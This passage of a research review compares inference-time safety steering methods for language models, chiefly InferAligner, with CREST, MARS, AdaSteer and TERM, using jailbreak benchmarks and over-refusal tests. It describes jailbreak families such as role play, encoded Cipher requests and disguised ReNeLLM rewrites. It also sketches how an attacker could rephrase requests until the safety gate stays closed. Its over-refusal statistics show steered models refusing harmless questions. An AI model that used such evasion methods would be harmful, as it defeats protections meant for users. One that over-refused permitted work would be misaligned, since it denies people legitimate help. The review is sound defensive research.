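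The choice of aligned model can also matter. *To Intervene or Not* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) tested pairs drawn from nine models with NUDGING, an existing method in which a small aligned model supplies the next token whenever the larger model's confidence is low. On XSTest, Gemma-2-9b scored 90% with a small Llama model as its guide and 47% with a small Qwen model. Qwen models guided by another Qwen model did badly on every benchmark, so belonging to the same family did not guarantee success. Overlap between the two models' vocabularies did not predict which pairs would work either. The best warning sign was the amount of guidance, as pairs in which the guide supplied more than about a fifth of the tokens tended to do worse.

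Gan and colleagues count InferAligner among the methods that never check whether the guidance is reliable. This is fair, because InferAligner adds whatever vector the aligned model provides. But Gan and colleagues tested only guidance by tokens, and a vector from a model with the same base may be more reliable. Wang and colleagues reported success with every model family they tried, though their aligned model always had the same base as the target.

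*Beyond Token-Level Guidance*, by the same group, describes another way guidance by tokens fails. When Qwen3-8B guided a specialised mathematics model, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 79.0% to 27.7%. Most of the wrong outputs (84.8%) contained the correct answer, but Qwen's influence kept the specialised model from stopping there, and it went on to write a different number.

The group's proposed remedy, CREST, returns to steering activations but does not require the two models to share a base. For each layer, it fits a map between the models' activations, much as Poppi and colleagues do, and uses it to convert the aligned model's safety direction. CREST also replaces InferAligner's yes-or-no gate with a variable steering strength, which it sets by having the target model write a short trial answer and scoring how dangerous it looks. It steers only the beginning of the real answer. The group reports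 gains of up to 22.2% over other methods on safety benchmarks, with improvements for models specialised in code and mathematics, while the medical model, which was already well aligned, remained so.

The paper also claims that CREST's design makes it unable to stop a model from ending its answer, because CREST doesn't change the token probabilities. This claim is too strong, since a model computes those probabilities from the activations that CREST changes.

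## What the tests of InferAligner found

Wang and colleagues ran their main tests on three versions of Llama2-7B that they had fine-tuned for finance, medicine and mathematics. With InferAligner, the three models gave one harmful answer to 2,868 harmful prompts, and their accuracy on specialist tasks did not change. The results were much less favourable in a later comparison on models that were already aligned, where InferAligner stopped between 66% and 72% of jailbreaks and made the models refuse more harmless questions.

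### The main experiment

Wang and colleagues measured safety with the 456 AdvBench requests they had not used to extract the vectors. They also put 50 of those requests into each of ten jailbreak templates to make 500 jailbreak prompts. The templates included role play, claims of special privileges and strings found by an optimiser. They measured usefulness with three financial text-classification tasks, the MedQA exam questions and GSM8K.

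GPT-3.5 Turbo judged whether each answer was harmful. On 120 answers that the team had labelled by hand, it was right 98.2% of the time, while a simple search for stock refusal phrases was right 60.8% of the time. GPT-4 did slightly worse, at 97.5%, because it tended to class nonsense as harmful. The judge's instructions were to treat gibberish as harmless, so a low attack success rate (ASR) could also mean that steering had reduced the model's output to gibberish. That probably didn't happen here, since the steered answers scored close to 5 out of 5 on the separate safety scale and the printed examples are coherent refusals.

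Each cell in the table gives the figures for the finance, medicine and mathematics models, in that order and in per cent.

| Protection | ASR, plain requests | ASR, jailbreak prompts | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4 / 31.6 / 36.8 | 48.2 / 21.4 / 42.2 | 92.9 / 42.7 / 39.0 |
| Self-Reminder prompt | 25.0 / 29.2 / 14.9 | 34.8 / 25.8 / 37.2 | 92.8 / 43.4 / 38.0 |
| Goal Priority prompt | 21.3 / 11.0 / 7.5 | 25.8 / 13.6 / 4.2 | 92.4 / 43.8 / 39.3 |
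| DPO after domain training | 0.0 / 4.6 / 3.7 | 1.0 / 20.4 / 11.6 | 93.0 / 41.6 / 26.8 |
| 100 safety examples in domain training | 0.7 / 0.0 / 0.2 | 13.4 / 0.6 / 14.0 | 92.9 / 40.1 / 36.7 |
| Domain training on the chat model | 0.7 / 0.2 / 0.7 | 1.0 / 1.4 / 2.6 | 93.7 / 40.6 / 36.8 |
| InferAligner | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.2 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 92.9 / 42.7 / 39.0 |

The jailbreak prompts were a weaker test of these models than they would be of a chat model, because a jailbreak works by overcoming a refusal and these models had hardly learned to refuse. The unprotected medical model gave harmful answers to 31.6% of the plain requests but only 21.4% of the jailbreak prompts. Some templates may have confused a model trained on exam questions, and the judge would have counted a confused answer as harmless. The gate still had to open on requests inside a template, and it almost always did.

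### How the alternatives did

Self-Reminder and Goal Priority only add text to the prompt. Self-Reminder surrounds the user's request with instructions that discourage harmful content, and Goal Priority tells the model to put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. Models still gave many harmful answers with either method, and jailbreaks succeeded slightly more often against the medical model with Self-Reminder than without it. Goal Priority worked best on the mathematics model. In the January 2024 version, Wang and colleagues suggest that training in reasoning helped this model follow the prompt. Goal Priority also gave the highest accuracy in medicine and mathematics, possibly because such prompts tell the model to answer acceptable questions thoroughly.

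The DPO results varied widely by domain. Wang and colleagues used DPO to train the models on HH-RLHF, a public collection of human preferences between pairs of answers. In finance, DPO nearly matched InferAligner. In medicine it hardly changed how often jailbreaks succeeded, and in mathematics it cut accuracy by 12 points. This variation suggests that the training setup suited some of the models badly, so tuning it for each domain might give better results.

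Adding 100 safety examples to the domain data nearly eliminated harmful answers to plain requests. It also nearly eliminated successful jailbreaks in medicine, but 13% to 14% of jailbreak attempts still succeeded in finance and mathematics.

Fine-tuning Llama2-7B-chat instead of Llama2-7B was the simplest alternative to InferAligner and the strongest. The January version calls this "a widely applied and effective baseline in practice". The chat-based models gave harmful answers to 1 to 3 of the 456 plain requests and 5 to 13 of the 500 jailbreak prompts. The differences from InferAligner's results are about as small as the judge's error rate on the hand-labelled answers, which was just under 2%. A developer who already has the chat model therefore gains little safety by using InferAligner instead.

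The developer might gain accuracy. InferAligner's models scored 2.1 points higher than the chat-based ones in medicine and 2.2 points higher in mathematics, but 0.8 points lower in finance. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so the gap in mathematics amounts to 29 problems, and chance could produce a gap of that size between two equally good models. Still, the models trained with DPO or with safety examples also lost accuracy in both medicine and mathematics, which makes it more plausible that safety training really does reduce accuracy.

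### Other language models

Wang and colleagues repeated the tests with models fine-tuned from Llama 3, Qwen-7B and InternLM-7B, taking the steering vector from the chat version of each. The January version also covers Llama2-13B. They report large gains in safety and steady task accuracy for every model, which is good evidence that the method doesn't depend on some peculiarity of Llama 2. But all these tests used the same kinds of prompts, so they share the weaknesses of the main experiment.

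### LLaVA and harmful images

The image-and-text model LLaVA has a language component descended from Llama 2, but LLaVA's developers had given it no dedicated safety training. To test it, Wang and colleagues built MM-Harmful Bench, which contains 100 harmful requests that make sense only with an image. The requests cover ten kinds of harm, including fraud, theft and self-harm. GPT-4V judged the answers, and it agreed with the human labels on all 40 hand-labelled examples.

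With a steering vector from Llama 2's chat model, LLaVA refused all 100 harmful requests. It ran at almost its normal speed, whereas Goal Priority's long instructions slowed it considerably. Wang and colleagues conclude that the vector still works after a good deal of further training, including training on images.

However, the paper reports no test of LLaVA on harmless images. A gate that opened on every image would also have achieved a perfect score, and later work shows that this is a realistic danger. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) applied refusal directions taken from text prompts to newer models that accept images. Steering usually made the models refuse unsafe images more often than safe ones. But in Gemma 3, images produced activations that leaned strongly towards refusal whether they were safe or unsafe.

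Their method, MARS, corrects for this by estimating what all images have in common. It averages the model's activations on 128 randomly coloured images, which have no meaningful content, and subtracts that average $\mu$ from the activation $h$ of a new input. If what remains points towards refusal, MARS pushes the activation along the refusal direction $\hat{d}$, which has length 1. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the rule simplifies to:

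$$h' = \begin{cases} h + r\,\hat{d} & \text{if } (h - \mu) \cdot \hat{d} > 0 \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$r$ is the distance from the corrected activation to the nearer of two averages, one for text prompts the model accepted and one for those it refused. The rule is very similar to InferAligner's, as both use a yes-or-no gate followed by a push. The main differences are that MARS removes the effect of the image, adjusts the size of the push to the input, steers only one layer and takes its direction from the target's own language model.

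The correction greatly reduced refusals of safe images. D'Incà and colleagues asked Molmo2, a recent open model, to caption pairs of safe and unsafe images. With MARS, it refused 68.1% of the unsafe images and 7.3% of the safe ones. Without the correction, it refused 97.1% of the unsafe images and 99.2% of the safe ones. But even the full method lowered Qwen3.5's accuracy on MMMU, a set of exam questions with images, from 50.8% to 38.2%.

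InferAligner has no such correction, and its extraction prompts contain only text, so its gate may have opened on LLaVA's inputs partly because they included images. Running the steered model on ordinary photographs would show whether this happened.

D'Incà and colleagues also tested a LLaVA model, which refused only 33 of the 100 harmful text prompts used to find its refusal direction. MARS raised the model's refusal rate from near zero by 32 points on one set of harmful images and 28 points on another. InferAligner's perfect score may be partly due to the chat model, which supplies a clearer refusal direction than LLaVA could. But the benchmarks differ too much to be sure, since MARS was tested on captioning unsafe images and InferAligner on requests for help with crimes.

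### What the original tests left out

The main tests did not include harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how much of a drug is fatal. A medical assistant will receive many questions like these.

Wang and colleagues also did not test attacks designed against InferAligner. Their jailbreak set includes optimised strings, but these are fixed templates that were not optimised against the gate. Someone with a copy of the model could search for wording that keeps the gate's score below zero while preserving the request, then try it on the deployed system. This threat is more realistic than an attack on the copy itself, because anyone with full control of the copy could just switch InferAligner off. A user without a copy could keep rephrasing a request until the gate stays closed.

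### A later comparison on aligned models

In *TERM*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure both resistance to jailbreaks and over-refusal. They compare their own method with InferAligner and six other defences on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They use seven types of jailbreak, and test over-refusal on harmless prompts that contain alarming words, 250 from XSTest and 300 from OKTest.

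One of the other defences is AdaSteer, which Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, designed to replace a fixed steering strength with one that depends on the prompt. AdaSteer uses two vectors:

$$h' = h + \lambda_r v_r + \lambda_c v_c$$

The vector $v_r$ pushes the model towards refusal, and $v_c$ pushes it towards compliance. AdaSteer sets the strength of each from the prompt's position along a corresponding direction, using a straight line fitted to examples. Prompts that lie further from refusal get a stronger push towards it, and prompts that look more harmless get a stronger push towards compliance. The push towards compliance can therefore prevent AdaSteer from refusing a harmless question, whereas InferAligner has nothing to offset its push towards refusal once its gate opens.

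While the model writes, TERM measures how widely one layer's attention is spread and compares this with the spread on the prompt. If the spread stays larger for several tokens, TERM shrinks or reverses that layer's contribution to the running total, without using a steering vector.

Each cell below gives the percentage of jailbreaks blocked, followed by the percentages of XSTest and OKTest prompts refused.

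| Defence | Llama-3.1 | Qwen2.5 | Gemma-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.1 / 7.2 / 4.0 | 41.4 / 4.0 / 6.0 | 30.3 / 16.8 / 10.7 |
| InferAligner | 71.9 / 24.4 / 14.7 | 65.9 / 7.2 / 6.0 | 70.7 / 34.8 / 16.3 |
| AdaSteer | 91.9 / 1.6 / 2.7 | 91.7 / 4.8 / 13.0 | 85.9 / 6.4 / 8.0 |
| TERM | 97.0 / 1.2 / 1.7 | 98.4 / 1.2 / 0.0 | 89.3 / 5.2 / 8.3 |

InferAligner blocked far more jailbreaks than the undefended models, but it also made two of the three models refuse many more harmless questions. Llama-3.1 refused 61 of 250 harmless XSTest questions with InferAligner, up from 18 without it. On every model, AdaSteer and TERM blocked more jailbreaks than InferAligner and refused fewer harmless XSTest questions.

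InferAligner's results varied widely between attacks. It blocked at least 90% of the optimised prompts from two methods, GCG and AutoDAN, on all three models. On Qwen2.5 it blocked only 11% of ReNeLLM attacks, which rewrite the request and hide it inside another task. It blocked none of the Cipher attacks, which encode the request, on either Llama-3.1 or Qwen2.5. This pattern fits a gate that checks the prompt once and misses well-disguised harmful requests.

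### Where the figures came from

All 21 of InferAligner's jailbreak scores in *TERM*, for seven attacks on three models, are identical to those Zhao and colleagues published a year earlier. The over-refusal scores match too, except that the earlier paper appears to have swapped the labels for XSTest and OKTest. The simplest explanation is that Dang and colleagues reused the earlier numbers, though they do not say so. The two papers therefore provide only one test of InferAligner, run by a team with a rival method.

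The reuse matters most for Cipher. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o only whether an answer explicitly rejected the request, so a nonsense reply from a model that failed to decode the message would count as a successful attack. On this measure, all three undefended models blocked 0% of Cipher attacks. But Dang and colleagues tested nine other undefended models, including one with only 0.6 billion parameters, which blocked between 91% and 99%. When they removed key parts of TERM, it did worse than no defence on the other six attacks overall but still blocked 99% of Cipher attacks on Llama-3.1. The two teams probably applied different standards. Without Cipher, InferAligner's averages rise to 83.8%, 76.8% and 78.5%, while AdaSteer and TERM range from 87.5% to 98.7%. InferAligner still blocks fewer attacks than the other two on every model, but by a smaller margin.

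Zhao and colleagues describe their InferAligner baseline in two sentences, without giving the layers, the intervention strength, the extraction prompts or the source of the steering vector. They tuned AdaSteer on a validation set that included four other jailbreak templates and harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. If InferAligner received no similar tuning, a higher gate threshold or a lower intervention strength might have reduced its over-refusal.

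One of their results is encouraging for InferAligner. On AlpacaEval, a broad set of everyday instructions, a judge preferred the steered models' answers to the undefended models' answers between 47% and 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Two defences that change the model's word selection scored below 3%. If InferAligner's gate opened on most commands, a risk given its extraction prompts, many of these answers would have been refusals and the scores much lower. The gate in this baseline therefore seems to work on ordinary commands and to fail mainly on alarming vocabulary.

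All three targets were already aligned chat models, whereas InferAligner was designed for models that never learned to refuse. An aligned target has no obvious need for a vector from a safer related model, so the vector may well have come from the target itself, which would leave the method's main innovation untested. The over-refusal figures may also not apply to a domain model. A chat model that is already somewhat likely to refuse a question about killing a Python process may need only slight steering to refuse it, while a medical model built on Llama2-7B starts with much less tendency to refuse. Neither team ran XSTest or OKTest on such a model.
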